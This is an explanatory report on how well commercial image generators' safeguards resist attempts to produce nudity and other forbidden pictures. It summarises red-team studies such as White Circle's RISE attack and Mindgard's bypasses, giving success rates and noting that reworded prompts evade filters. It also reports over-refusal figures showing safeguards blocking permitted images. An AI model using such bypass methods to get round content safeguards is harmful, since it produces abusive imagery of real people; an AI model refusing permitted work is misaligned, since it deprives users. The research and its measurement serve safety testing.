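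Mindgard sells this kind of security testing and argues in its post about the two chatbots that organizations need independent testers. This gives the firm a commercial reason to publicize its most shocking results, though it doesn't make the pictures any less real. Mindgard hasn't published how many attempts it made or what share succeeded, so the examples could have come from prompts that worked nearly every time or only once in a hundred attempts. Its founder, Peter Garraghan, told Axios that the technique could be adapted to make deepfakes of real people, but the firm has published no test of that claim.

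## How do current commercial systems hold up when violations are counted strictly?

Mustafa and colleagues reported success rates of 49 to 74 percent for handwritten prompts on four commercial services. Success rates for nudity were much lower on most of the commercial generators tested with stricter scoring, even when a program could send thousands of requests. Kharlapenko and colleagues, of the AI security company White Circle, tested DALL·E 3, Google's Nano Banana 2, Leonardo.ai and GPT Image 2, the model behind ChatGPT Images 2.0. Their main results count only pictures that team members confirmed as explicit nudity.

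### Earlier attacks, scored again

The team first reran several automated attacks that other researchers had published. One of them, RPG-RT, trains a language model to write prompts, starting from handwritten ones. Its creators reported a success rate of 31 percent on DALL·E 3. In the rerun, 17 of 33 prompts (52 percent) succeeded according to NudeNet, but Gemini, applying the team's strict criteria, flagged violations in only 3 of 990 images.

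The drop is real but smaller than it looks, because the first figure is a share of prompts and the second is a share of images. Per prompt, the strict rate could be as high as 9 percent. When the team retrained RPG-RT with the strict judge instead of NudeNet, the share of violating images rose to 1.7 percent.

Three other methods (SneakyPrompt, PGJ and MACPrompt) succeeded 92 to 100 percent of the time on older open-weight models, close to what their creators had reported. On DALL·E 3, a commercial system, all three scored zero. They also scored zero there under the methods' own judges, so stricter judging doesn't explain the result.

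The highest published success rate for DALL·E 3, 86 percent, comes from a method called FGPI and has not been directly retested. Because FGPI's creators had released no code, Kharlapenko and colleagues built their own version and ran it on a laboratory system, an open-weight generator behind OpenAI's moderation filter. Strict scoring cut its success rate from 73 percent of prompts to 7 percent. This is a good reason to doubt the 86 percent figure, but it doesn't refute it. The team calls all of these reruns best-effort reproductions, because some of the methods depend on unpublished prompts or training data.

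They also sent DALL·E 3 and GPT Image 2 2,048 prompts that another group had released, much as a casual user might copy a prompt from the internet. Gemini counted 0.8 percent as successes on DALL·E 3 and none on GPT Image 2. However, a program had written the prompts to attack an older open-weight model, so they may never have worked on a commercial service.

The team's statement that companies have often patched handwritten prompts is plausible, but the paper doesn't give success rates from before and after a patch. Some of the old prompts may also have seemed to work only because a bad judge counted them as successes. Companies haven't patched everything, since RPG-RT's few confirmed successes mostly repeated or recombined pieces of the handwritten prompts it started with.

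### What RISE achieved

RISE, the team's own automated attack, searches for promising approaches in its first stage and uses only the best ones in its second. The table gives the share of prompts that produced nudity in at least one of three images.

| System | Search stage, confirmed by people | Final stage, flagged by Gemini | Final stage, confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 5.2% | 24.4% | 13.3% |
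| Nano Banana 2 | 5.7% | 15.8% | 9.5% |
| GPT Image 2 | 1.5% | 5.1% | 3.3% |
| Leonardo.ai | 40.1% | – | – |

Leonardo.ai went through only the search stage, so its 40.1 percent failure rate should be compared with the other systems' search-stage rates of 1.5 to 5.7 percent. It failed at least seven times as often as any of them. Most news stories quoted 13.3 percent, the rate for DALL·E 3, which OpenAI had retired in May, before the paper appeared.

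RISE clearly outperformed the older attacks on DALL·E 3, though by less than "13 percent against near zero" suggests. If Gemini flagged at least one of three images for 24.4 percent of prompts, it flagged at least 8.1 percent of all images. That is at least about five times the equivalent figure for the retrained RPG-RT, which is 1.7 percent.

A system that only 3.3 percent of prompts get past still doesn't stop anyone who is willing to keep trying. The final stage had a budget of 1,500 images per system, or 500 prompts at three images each, and 3.3 percent of 500 is about 16 successful prompts. The true count may be a little lower, because 336 is the only number of prompts up to 500 that fits both of the final-stage rates published for GPT Image 2, and it would mean 11 successes. Either way, an unattended program got past the strictest of these systems more than ten times, after a search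 stage that had already produced about a dozen successes.

At the same rate, a person who had RISE's final-stage prompts for GPT Image 2, picked ten at random and generated three images from each would have about a 28 percent chance of getting at least one explicit picture. With two prompts, the chance would be about 6 percent. Casual users don't have these prompts because the team has withheld them. The team also did not test what an untrained person could write.

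### Higher rates outside nudity

Nudity was one of the better-defended categories. The next table gives the final-stage rates for nudity and the team's estimates for four other kinds of content.

| Category | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT Image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 13.3% | 9.5% | 3.3% |
| Self-injury | 0.9% | 47.0% | 11.2% |
| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% |
| Hate | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% |
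| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% |

Human reviewers confirmed every success counted in the nudity figures and in the 0.9 percent for self-injury on DALL·E 3. The other figures are Gemini's counts, multiplied by the share of its flags that were correct in a human-labelled sample. This correction is sometimes large. For graphic violence on Nano Banana 2, Gemini flagged 54.9 percent of prompts, but only 38 percent of its flags in the sample were correct, so the corrected figure is about 21 percent.

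The most striking figure, 47 percent for self-injury on Nano Banana 2, needed little correction. Gemini flagged 50.5 percent of prompts, and about 37 of its 40 flags in the labelled sample were right. Allowing for the size of that sample, the estimate would still be at least 40 percent. Its weak point is the labels, because the same team's agreement on self-injury in DALL·E 3 images was only fair (a kappa of .38) and other labellers might have drawn the line elsewhere. But disagreement about borderline images probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 47 percent on Google's model and 0.9 percent on OpenAI's older DALL·E 3. The DALL·E 3 rate was that low even though the team had given RISE a different language model for that run, because the usual one had found too few violations.

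### Did newer models do worse?

OpenAI and Google released new image models after the original tests, and White Circle reported results for two of them in October 2026. EURweb reports bypass success rates of 20.7 percent for Google's Nano Banana 2.1, up from 9.5 percent for its predecessor, and 7.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, up from 3.3 percent for GPT Image 2. Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* reports that White Circle called both new models much easier to bypass than the old ones.

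The older rates in that comparison are the ones people confirmed. EURweb reports that White Circle judged images by criteria calibrated against human reviewers. That describes how Gemini was set up, but not whether anyone checked the new successes by hand, which considerably affects the comparison. If people confirmed the new rates too, both models failed more than twice as often as their predecessors, and chance is very unlikely to explain the increase, assuming about 500 prompts per model as before.

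If the new rates are Gemini's unchecked counts, they should be compared with 15.8 and 5.1 percent. The increases would then be about 30 and 50 percent, and differences of that size would occur by chance roughly 4 and 8 times in 100. People confirmed about six in ten of the successes that Gemini counted on the older models. If the same proportion held for the new models, their rates would be roughly 12 and 5 percent, which is still worse than before, but not drastically.

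The 7.8 percent figure for OpenAI is for Flare, one of the two models released as ChatGPT Images 2.5, so it is weak evidence about the other, Sunburst. In *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's advice to use Sunburst where editing precision matters most and Flare for fast everyday images, and takes Sunburst to be the stronger model.

White Circle suggests that more capable models may also be better at following unusual instructions, or that companies may be putting more work into capabilities than into safeguards. Watson notes that neither explanation has been proved. Part of the increase may also reflect a stronger attack. The original paper found that approaches RISE discovers on one system can be used to begin the search on another, and the follow-up may have started with what had worked on the older models.

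White Circle has a commercial interest in these findings. Its Hugging Face profile lists AI safety and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) as its fields, and it has published a benchmark for moderation models. Infobae reports that its founder, Denis Shilov, wants governments to require evaluations by independent third parties, which would presumably bring work to firms like White Circle. The original paper doesn't seem designed to produce the most alarming number, since having people check Gemini's verdicts nearly halved the headline rate. The follow-up has had less scrutiny, and its result is more favorable to the company's interests.

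### OpenAI's own figures

OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that its safeguards work, reported low violation rates. For the September release, it ran a fixed set of prompts designed to provoke violations through its complete system and used an automated grader to count the forbidden images that would have reached the user. The overall rate was 1.09 percent for Sunburst, 1.41 percent for Flare and 1.64 percent for Images 2.0. For sexual content, the rates were 0.52, 1.04 and 2.07 percent, respectively.

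By this measure, Flare let through half as many sexual images as the older system, whereas White Circle found that it let through more than twice as many. The contradiction is weaker than it looks because OpenAI's three percentages for sexual content are consistent with 1, 2 and 4 images out of 193 prompts, so Flare's improvement may be a difference of only two images. OpenAI says that none of the differences in unsafe images shown is statistically significant. The 0.00 percent that both new models scored for extremism is consistent with a set of only 39 prompts, and a system with a true failure rate of 2 percent would have about a 45 percent chance of passing all 39.

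The two sources report similar rates for the older system, Images 2.0. OpenAI's figure for sexual content is 2.07 percent, close to the 1.5 percent RISE achieved while still searching. RISE then doubled its rate by concentrating on what had worked, which isn't possible with a fixed list of prompts. OpenAI's test measures how often a known set of difficult requests gets through, so a model could improve on that set while becoming easier to bypass for an attacker who learns from each failure. Neither test used a representative sample of what people ask for, as OpenAI says of its own.

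OpenAI's breakdown also suggests that preventing nudity depends unusually heavily on filters. About 85 to 89 percent of the sexual prompts were blocked, and only 10 to 15 percent produced a harmless picture. For hate prompts, 83 to 90 percent produced a harmless picture. If a filter for sexual content became slightly weaker, there might be little else to prevent violations.

### Why other studies found much higher rates

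The two bodies of evidence are most comparable on Google's service. Mustafa and colleagues' best family of handwritten prompts worked on Gemini 71 percent of the time, while RISE got nudity from Nano Banana 2 with 9.5 percent of its prompts. Experiments have firmly established that the judge, the category and the system can each change a success rate several times over. There is decent evidence that where the policy line is drawn matters as much. The test date also matters, but not in a consistent direction, and the effect of the interface is mostly guesswork. We can also only guess how much each factor contributed to the 71 percent, because Mustafa and colleagues don't name their judge or the version of Gemini they tested.

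An inaccurate judge could explain much of the gap between the Nottingham study's 71 percent and RISE's rate. Kharlapenko and colleagues labelled 22 of 87 images from Nano Banana 2 as explicit, but InternVL2's published precision and recall imply that it flagged about 72. Using it as the judge would have raised the measured violation rate from 25 percent to 83 percent. If the Nottingham study's judge were equally inaccurate, the 71 percent would fall to about 21 percent, which is still more than twice RISE's rate.

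Rates are also high when people judge the images. Choi and colleagues' labellers confirmed that ChatGPT produced fake political pictures for 68 to 86 percent of rewritten requests. Chu and colleagues' labellers found that GPT Image 2 produced hateful cartoon images for 68.0 percent of editing requests, although RISE got confirmed nudity from the same model for only 3.3 percent of prompts. Lenient judging software can't explain the difference between those two rates.

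Much of the variation comes from the category of content. On GPT Image 2, RISE's own estimates range from 3.3 percent for nudity to 31.0 percent for hate, with the same attack and the same company's safeguards. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL* (2026), an outside evaluation of Google's Nano Banana Pro, similarly found that the model reliably suppresses nudity but often misses violations that depend on meaning or legal context, such as copyright infringement. The model complied with the benchmark's rules 65.59 percent of the time, but those rules come from regulations, so some of the failures may be pictures that Google permits.

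Differences in prompt category probably can't explain the whole gap on Gemini, though. Mustafa and colleagues describe their prompts as covering nudity and violence, and RISE's estimate for graphic violence on Nano Banana 2 is 20.9 percent. Averaging that with the 9.5 percent estimate, however the two are weighted, can't produce a rate of 71 percent.

The choice of which pictures count as violations can change the measured rate most, even when every picture is labelled correctly. In the small Gemini test reported in *Safety Evaluation of Google's Gemini Nano Banana Image Model*, counting suggestive pictures as well as explicit ones raised the rate from 29 to 79 percent. RISE counted only explicit pictures as successful bypasses and treated borderline ones as failures. Mustafa and colleagues don't say how they handled borderline pictures. If they counted them as successes, that alone could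 produce a gap of the size seen on Gemini. RISE's standard also isn't identical to company policy. Its labellers judged how explicit a picture was, not whether an exception for art or education applied, so even the strict rates may include a few permitted images.

The clearest evidence about systems comes from a laboratory test in which Kharlapenko and colleagues changed only the setting of OpenAI's filter. By Gemini's count, 1,444 requests produced 51 violations under a loose setting, and 1,550 requests produced 3 under a strict one. The success rate of an attack trained on the loose setting fell from 13 percent to zero under the strict one. Differences between companies can be just as large, as Leonardo.ai's 40.1 percent shows. RISE was not tested on Grok, Qwen or Sora, so the high rates that Mustafa and colleagues found on those three could partly reflect weaker safeguards. That wouldn't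 explain their Gemini result, unless the version they used was much weaker than Nano Banana 2.

Test dates may explain why results differ, because companies keep changing their safeguards. Mindgard says it got around OpenAI's fix for the widely shared prompt. *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, a BBC story on MyJoyOnline, describes a second case. OpenAI said it had fixed an earlier technique for making nude deepfakes of real people, but Mindgard showed the BBC a new picture made another way. A study that tested only the original prompts would have recorded an improvement in both cases.

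Newer models don't reliably do better either. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, reran the Brennan Center for Justice's spring tests of election disinformation on six image generators in October and found real safety improvements at only one company. Google may have tightened Gemini's safeguards since the Nottingham tests, which date from April 2026 or earlier, but nobody has rerun the same prompts to check.

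Handwritten prompts may also be better than automated ones. When Kharlapenko and colleagues removed most of the human guidance from RISE and instructed its language model only to get past the safeguards, the success rate on the laboratory system dropped from 3.7 percent to 0.3 percent. The model was evidently poor at this without guidance. A person who has studied image filters for years might well write prompts that RISE would never find. But this would explain the gap on Gemini only if those prompts worked about seven times as often as the final prompts from RISE's 2,500-image search, even though RISE could use the results of that search to improve its prompts.

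The remaining difference is that Mustafa and colleagues used the services' public interfaces, while RISE sent its requests through APIs. An app may add checks that an API lacks, which would make the Nottingham rates harder to explain. But it may also rewrite a prompt more vividly, or let a user lead up to a picture over several messages, which would make them easier to explain. Sending the same prompts to the Gemini app and Google's API on the same day, with the same people judging the pictures, would show which effect is larger.

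## What stops a casual user, and what does it cost everyone else?

Every safeguard stops some kinds of request better than others and also blocks some pictures that break no rule. Companies publish more about how well their safeguards stop violations than about what they wrongly block. OpenAI's system cards for Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 both estimate how many violating images get through, but neither gives a rate of wrongly refused requests.

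### Filters on the prompt

Prompt filters work best on plain requests and much less well on reworded ones. Li and colleagues compared several detectors after setting each one to wrongly flag 5 percent of harmless prompts, so that none could look better by blocking more. A basic text classifier caught only about 25 percent of the unsafe prompts. It did worst on a collection that *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes as gathered from online communities, catching 11 percent of the nudity prompts and 21 percent of the violent ones. Those prompts are probably the closest in the test to what a casual user would copy. OpenAI's prompt check, which caught 77 percent of violations in the standard mode of Images 2.0, is evidently much better than this classifier, although the prompts were different.

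Attacks in ordinary language may be harder to detect than machine-made gibberish. When Qi and colleagues tested a detector they had built, attacks that replaced explicit words with milder ones succeeded 1.3 to 5.5 percent of the time, while those that inserted strange symbols succeeded at most 1.1 percent of the time. The symbols leave a distinctive trace in the generator's internal representation of the prompt, whereas a reworded request looks more like any other sentence.

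Prompt filters also flag some harmless prompts. *InGuard* tested two small text classifiers, which wrongly flagged 8 and 13 percent of the harmless prompts they were given. Some of these harmless prompts were deliberately close to a forbidden category, so the rate for everyday requests is presumably lower.

### Safeguards inside the generator

In a chat app, the language model that receives the request can also refuse it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) gives a rare measurement of both the benefit and the downside of these refusals. OpenAI tested its image system with filters alone, then with the chat model also allowed to refuse.

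| Test prompts | Safeguards | Violating output | Permitted requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by outside testers to cause failures | Filters only | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| | Filters and chat refusals | 2.9% | 14.4% |
| Based on real-world scenarios | Filters only | 7.1% | 0.4% |
| | Filters and chat refusals | 6.8% | 0.7% |

On the testers' prompts, the extra layer stopped about a third of the remaining violations but more than doubled the wrongful refusals. On the realistic prompts, it changed neither much. OpenAI chose the realistic prompts from its safety categories, so 7 percent is not the share of violations in ordinary traffic. The figures date from March 2025, and OpenAI has since changed both the model and the safeguards.

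*InGuard*, a newer design, grades each prompt as unsafe, risky or benign. It blocks unsafe prompts, tries to correct risky ones instead of refusing them, and leaves benign ones alone. It bases the grade on the prompt's embeddings, which are lists of numbers that the generator uses to represent the meaning of the words.

A risky prompt goes to a second component, which removes one word at a time to estimate which words push the prompt toward a forbidden concept. It then replaces each word's embedding with a mixture:

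new embedding = (1 − γ) × original embedding + γ × cleaned embedding

The cleaned embedding is the original with the forbidden concepts subtracted. The value of γ is close to 0 for words that seem harmless and close to 1 for the most suspicious ones. The mixture makes the change gradual, whereas a simple cutoff would leave one word untouched and erase another that was only slightly more suspicious. When the correction works, a nude figure may come out clothed, or a gory scene may become a medical one.

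The correction made only 30 to 68 percent of the unsafe pictures safe, depending on the generator. A third component therefore estimates what the finished picture will look like about halfway through generation, and stops the process if the estimate seems to break a rule.

Without safeguards, the five open-weight generators in the test produced violating images for 43 to 56 percent of all prompts. InGuard reduced this to between 1.2 and 2.1 percent. A conventional pair of filters, one for the prompt and one for the finished image, did almost as well, at 1.2 to 3.0 percent. InGuard's advantage over these filters was larger for people with harmless requests. It blocked or noticeably altered 2.6 to 4.5 percent of harmless images, compared with 9.3 to 10.6 percent for the filters.

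Part of that gain may come from the settings, because the researchers did not adjust the two systems to let through the same share of violations. Looser conventional filters would have blocked fewer harmless images. The test was also limited to pornography, gore and five cartoon characters.

Li and colleagues' comparison is fairer in this respect because every detector had the same false-alarm rate. Their own detector compares the generator's internal activity with and without the prompt at three early points during generation. It caught 92 to 96 percent of unsafe prompts, depending on the generator. Among the prompts from online communities, it caught at least 95 percent of those for nudity and 83 percent of those for violence. Both teams used fixed sets of prompts, so their results don't show what happens when a user rewords a prompt after a refusal.

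### How strict should the image check be?

A check on the finished image can block a visible violation whether the user asked for it plainly, reworded the request or never asked for it. This is stronger than blocking a prompt that people are sharing, which leaves other wordings open. Mindgard, for example, found that a minor variation got past OpenAI's fix. Rewording is less help against an image check because a nude picture has to show nudity to be of any use to the person requesting it.

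An experiment by Kharlapenko and colleagues suggests that a stricter check can stop attacks that get past a lenient one. They put OpenAI's moderation filter around an open-weight generator. The filter scores each picture from 0 to 1 for sexual content, and the operator chooses the score at which to block it. The team trained two automated attacks with the threshold at 0.85, which blocks only pictures the filter rates as almost certainly sexual. When they lowered the threshold for finished images to 0.05 and left the generator unchanged, the attacks' success rates fell from 8.3 and 13.0 percent of images to zero.

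Training the same attacks against the strict threshold from the start also produced nothing, because these programs learn from their successes and had almost none at that setting. A casual user who gets only refusals has a similar problem, since each refusal reveals little about what would have worked. A few violations still got through when the team supplied a set of starting prompts, mostly because of those prompts rather than anything the program had learned.

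A stricter filter also blocks some permitted pictures, because their scores overlap with those of forbidden ones. Beach photographs, medical drawings and classical paintings can all show a lot of skin, so a filter may give them middling scores. Lowering the threshold to block violations in that range blocks these pictures too.

Suppose a service generates 100,000 permitted images and 100 violating ones. The numbers in this example are invented and do not describe OpenAI's filter.

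| Threshold | Violating images blocked | Violating images delivered | Permitted images blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 95 | 5 | 3,000 |

The strict setting stops 45 more violations but also blocks 2,900 more permitted images, or about 64 for each additional violation stopped. The number is high even though the setting blocks only 3 percent of permitted images, because permitted images outnumber violations by a thousand to one. On a service the size of OpenAI's, with 4 billion images a week, wrongly blocking even one image in 1,000 would mean about 4 million wrongly blocked images a week.

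Almost any company would accept losing 64 pictures to prevent one sexual image of a child, but probably not to prevent one image of a cartoon character that somebody owns. This is a good reason to set a separate threshold for each category of violation.

### What blocked users report

For a 2025 USENIX Security paper, Lan Gao and colleagues at the University of Chicago read the public policies of 14 generative AI tools and analyzed more than 1,000 Reddit posts about moderation. Users generally reported that the tools were effective at blocking obviously malicious content, and complained mostly about blocks on innocent work. Fiction writers were blocked for violence in historical and fantasy stories, and artists for ambiguous words. Explanations were often generic, and appeals, where they existed, could be very slow. One user was "afraid of triggering arbitrary warnings" and stopped using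 the tool.

The posts can't show how often wrongful blocks happen, because people who get the picture they wanted have little reason to write about moderation. The study also combines text and image tools, and some complaints, such as those from fiction writers, may be mainly about text.

Users also complained that identical requests had different outcomes. With image generators, this may happen because the filter checks the finished picture. The same prompt produces a different picture each time, so even a consistent filter may allow one and block the next.

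The researchers recommend that companies explain their decisions better, replace some blocks with warnings, and publish more of their rules, including lists of banned terms. Better explanations would help the fantasy writer, but also someone trying to reword a forbidden request. Publishing the banned terms would most harm a service that relies on its prompt filter, and would do much less harm to one that carefully checks every finished image. Warnings could help people who break a rule by accident, but would hardly deter someone who intends to humiliate a classmate.

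OpenAI has responded to complaints about overly strict enforcement mainly by loosening its rules, as it did for non-sexual pictures of swimwear and breastfeeding. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company changed its guidelines because of these complaints, according to the Brazilian news site Sampi. Complaints continued after that. In the forum post *API Issue*, a developer whose picture OpenAI's image check had blocked as sexual refused to contact the company's help bot, calling it a way to make support requests disappear.

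### Harm that the picture doesn't show

An image check can detect nudity, but not whether the person shown agreed to the picture. AI Forensics gives the example of an edit that removes a Muslim woman's hijab. The result may seriously violate her dignity and still be an ordinary portrait that no filter for sexual content would flag. The same portrait would be harmless if she had made it herself.

Some rules depend on facts that checking an image can't establish. In January 2026, Elon Musk wrote that Grok's adult setting was supposed to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults but not of real ones, according to The Independent's *Elon Musk’s X restricts Grok photo editing amid concerns about sexualised images*. A filter might recognize a celebrity, but it can't distinguish an invented face from a stranger's. The service has better evidence before it generates the image, because it can check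 whether the user uploaded a photograph.

Deceptive images raise the same difficulty. A realistic picture of a politician at a rally may contain nothing objectionable and mislead people only because the rally never took place. OpenAI attaches metadata and an invisible watermark to its images, which can help someone later confirm that a picture came from its products. These measures don't stop anyone from making the picture or help viewers who don't check for them.

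A company can avoid judging consent by refusing a whole class of edits. When OpenAI launched image generation in GPT-4o, it blocked all edits to realistic photographs of children. The uploaded photograph triggers a rule like this, so rewording the request doesn't get around it, but the rule also blocks harmless edits, such as a parent turning a child's photograph into a birthday card.

The rule also affects adults, because software has to estimate who is a child. In OpenAI's test on nearly 4,000 pictures, the classifier correctly identified 97 percent of realistic children but only 78 percent of realistic adults. It missed only about 1 percent of realistic people entirely, so it must have labelled about one adult in five as a child. OpenAI deliberately tuned the classifier to err in this direction, and young-looking adults may have been unusually common in the test. Accepting these errors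 is reasonable for child safety, but an adult who is refused an edit of their own photograph may never learn why.

### Action against accounts

Suspending accounts works best against persistent users. OpenAI told Sampi that users can lose their accounts for repeated violations, and its 2025 addendum describes an immediate ban for anyone who uploads a confirmed match to known child abuse material. In less clear-cut cases, suspension requires a pattern of violations, which a casual user may not leave. If a service wrongly blocks 1 percent of permitted requests, someone who requests 1,000 permitted pictures a year will be blocked about ten times, twice as many as someone who tries five times to get a forbidden picture and then gives up. A company that suspended accounts based only on the number of blocks would lose many of its most active legitimate users.

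The threat of suspension or prosecution may still deter people who believe the company can identify them. X cited accountability as a reason for limiting Grok's image features to paying subscribers, whom it can presumably trace more easily. Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, called the limit "monetising abuse". She also said a law making it a crime to create or request intimate images without consent would take effect that week.

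### What changed at X and xAI

Conger and colleagues report that X's first change, limiting image generation to subscribers, reduced the number of images Grok posted. But the limit did not apply to the standalone Grok app, where people could still generate images without paying, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

The second change, in mid-January, barred Grok's public account from generating revealing pictures of real people for anyone, including subscribers. X also said it would stop users from generating such pictures in places where they are illegal, but did not name the places.

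The two changes together probably removed most of the sexualized pictures from public view. AI Forensics found that the share of images showing minimal attire fell from about half to less than 10 percent. That would mean at least 80 percent fewer such pictures even if Grok had posted as many images as before, and the paywall had reduced that number too. But a stricter filter may not explain the whole drop in share. Subscribers may have asked for different pictures than free users had, or the craze may have been fading.

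There is much less evidence that safeguards improved for private requests. The Sunday Times' *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes, but regulatory fight far from over* (2026) reports that private requests for sexualized images appeared to be blocked in at least some places on January 15. Yet Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain succeeded with 45 of 55 prompts between January 14 and 16. Both findings could be accurate if the block depended on location or reached some users later than others. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* describes later tests by WIRED in which ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude blocked the problematic prompts. Gemini rejected one request but eventually produced a picture of a celebrity trapped in a giant's hand.

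A European Union ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect in the first week of December 2026. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) asks whether Europe needs more such rules or better enforcement of the ones it already had. Vergnolle argues that the existing law on large platforms should have helped prevent the Grok scandal.

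## Does more of the risk come from casual users or from skilled adversaries?

Commercial safeguards affect only people who use commercial services. Better safeguards could prevent much of the harm if most harmful pictures come from casual users typing requests into an app, but even a perfect filter at OpenAI or Google would prevent little of it if most come from skilled people running open-weight models on their own computers.

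One reason to worry more about casual users is that they far outnumber skilled adversaries. Hundreds of millions of people can open an image generator, and very few of them could write an automated attack. Another is that many casual users may act on impulse, with whatever tool they already have, and give up when it refuses. This second assumption matters most for safeguards, because if refused users go elsewhere, a better filter won't reduce the harm, even if casual users cause most of it.

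People who worry more about skilled adversaries accept that there are few of them but argue that each one produces far more than a casual user. Skilled people can also switch to an open-weight model when a service refuses them, so commercial safeguards barely affect their output. The weakness of this argument is that it depends on skilled adversaries producing enough per person to outweigh the larger number of casual users, which is an empirical question.

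### A simple model

A rough formula makes the disagreement easier to see:

images = people × share who try × tries per person × success rate

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a service has 10 million users, and 1 percent of them each try three times to get a forbidden image, for a total of 300,000 attempts. If 5 percent of the attempts succeed, they produce 15,000 images, and if 80 percent succeed, they produce 240,000. Now suppose that 1,000 skilled people each make 100 such images with open-weight models. They produce 100,000 images whatever the commercial service does.

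On these numbers, skilled people produce most of the violating images when a service's safeguards are good, but casual users produce more once the success rate passes about 33 percent. In January 2026, Reuters reporters succeeded with 67 to 82 percent of their plain requests to Grok, while three competitors declined every one. Casual users could therefore be the main source of these images at one company and a minor source at another.

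Differences in harm per image can reverse either ranking. At the 5 percent success rate, casual users do more total harm if their average picture is at least seven times as harmful as a skilled person's. At 80 percent, skilled people do more total harm if their average picture is at least two and a half times as harmful as a casual user's. Both ratios are plausible. A crude fake of a student may reach everyone she knows, while a polished fake of a film star may be one of thousands of similar fakes. But a skilled person can also make a convincing video and use it for blackmail.

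The answer also depends on whether we count pictures or victims. If each of the 100,000 casual users made three independent tries, each with a 5 percent chance of success, about 14,000 of them would get at least one picture. If each of those 14,000 targeted a different person, and each skilled adversary targeted ten, casual users would have more victims (14,000 against 10,000) despite making less than a sixth as many pictures.

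The formula treats the share of people who try as fixed, but it surely rises when requests succeed. Grok's output grew about 14-fold within days. If plain requests were already working, a higher success rate can't explain all of that growth, so more people must have been asking, presumably because they had seen the results. A good safeguard may therefore prevent more images than the formula suggests, because fewer people will try if requests are refused.

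### How many people make sexual fakes, and why?

Much of the evidence about people's motives concerns sexual fakes of real people. The most useful figures come from *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 7,231 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States. Umbach works at Google, and UNN's *One in 15 adults has experienced abuse involving AI-generated images* reports that Google supported research based on the same data.

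According to Hedrih's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (2026), 3.2 percent of respondents said they had created, shared or threatened to share such images without consent. The rate was 6.1 percent in Britain, 3.5 percent in Australia and 2.6 percent in the United States. Those rates average about 4.1 percent, so the researchers presumably gave more weight to the United States, which has the largest population.

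If 3.2 percent of all adults in the three countries had done this, that would be about 11 million people. That supports the premise that makers of sexual fakes are numerous, but the estimate is uncertain. The questions covered everything respondents had done since turning 18, and the total includes people who only shared or threatened to share an image. Rare behaviour is also hard to measure in commercial survey panels. If 2 percent of respondents answered carelessly and half of them happened to say yes, they would add a percentage point to the result. Some people who had done it would not admit it, which would lower the result.

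Creators most often said they wanted to experiment with the technology or show off. People who shared the images most often said they did it for fun or as a joke. These answers are loosely consistent with casual users acting on impulse. But someone who was experimenting may have typed one sentence into a chatbot or spent a month learning to run an open-weight model, and the published motives don't include that detail.

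Twenty-two percent of creators and 26 percent of sharers said they wanted to destroy the target's reputation, and 12 percent of creators and 20 percent of sharers said they did it for money. A refusal seems much less likely to stop these people than to stop someone who was curious. All these percentages come from at most about 300 people, so differences of a few points mean little.

Makers most often said they had targeted a current or former sexual partner. But in HealthDay's *Sexually Explicit Deepfakes Of Average Citizens Becoming More Common, Study Says* (2026), 56 percent of victims in the same three countries said they knew the person responsible only online, and 30 percent had met or dealt with that person face to face. Both accounts could be true, because victims can report only the images they find out about. They hear from a blackmailer, who has to contact them, but may never learn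 that a former partner made a picture and kept it or showed it only to friends.

Two other surveys suggest that the behaviour is common, but neither shows how many people have made sexual deepfakes. Fowler reports in *New research finds teens are making sexual deepfakes of people they know* that nearly one in five of 1,314 American teenagers had made sexual AI images or knew someone who had. Many of them could know the same person, so the share who made such images may be far smaller. Paul reports in *One in four Brits 'unconcerned' about AI deepfake porn images* that almost one in 20 of 1,700 people surveyed in Britain had made a deepfake of some kind, not necessarily a sexual one. More than one in ten said they would make one in the future.

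### Does a refusal end the attempt?

The ideal study would recruit volunteers who agree to share their browsing history, then count how many visit another generator or an undressing site within a day of a generator refusing their request. A company can't do this by itself because it can't see where people go after they leave.

Activity after a law passes or a website closes is easier to observe. On April 28, 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which prohibits publishing real or AI-generated intimate images without consent. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known sites for sexual fakes, shut down after losing a service provider. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, measured activity on three other forums before and after these events.

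They used a method called synthetic control to estimate what would have happened without the vote and the closure. For each forum, they built a weighted mixture of its ordinary pornographic categories that had closely tracked the category for fakes before the House vote. They treated any later gap between the two as the effect of the vote and the closure.

On a forum the researchers call Website A, the category for fakes gained an average of 737 posts and 111 newly active contributors a week relative to the mixture. On Website B, the category for AI-generated images gained 103 posts a week, while the categories for fakes and celebrities did not change significantly. A 4chan board where people request sexual images gained about 3,300 posts a week. The researchers read the titles and text of 1,000 posts that opened threads on that board, and 86.1 percent asked for a sexual fake.

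Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the two events mainly moved activity to other sites. Their data are strong evidence that activity on these forums did not fall, but weaker evidence that people moved there from MrDeepfakes. By their figures, MrDeepfakes collected about 49,000 posts in seven years, or roughly 130 a week. Website A alone gained more than five times that weekly average, although MrDeepfakes may have been busier near the end, and posts on different sites aren't equivalent.

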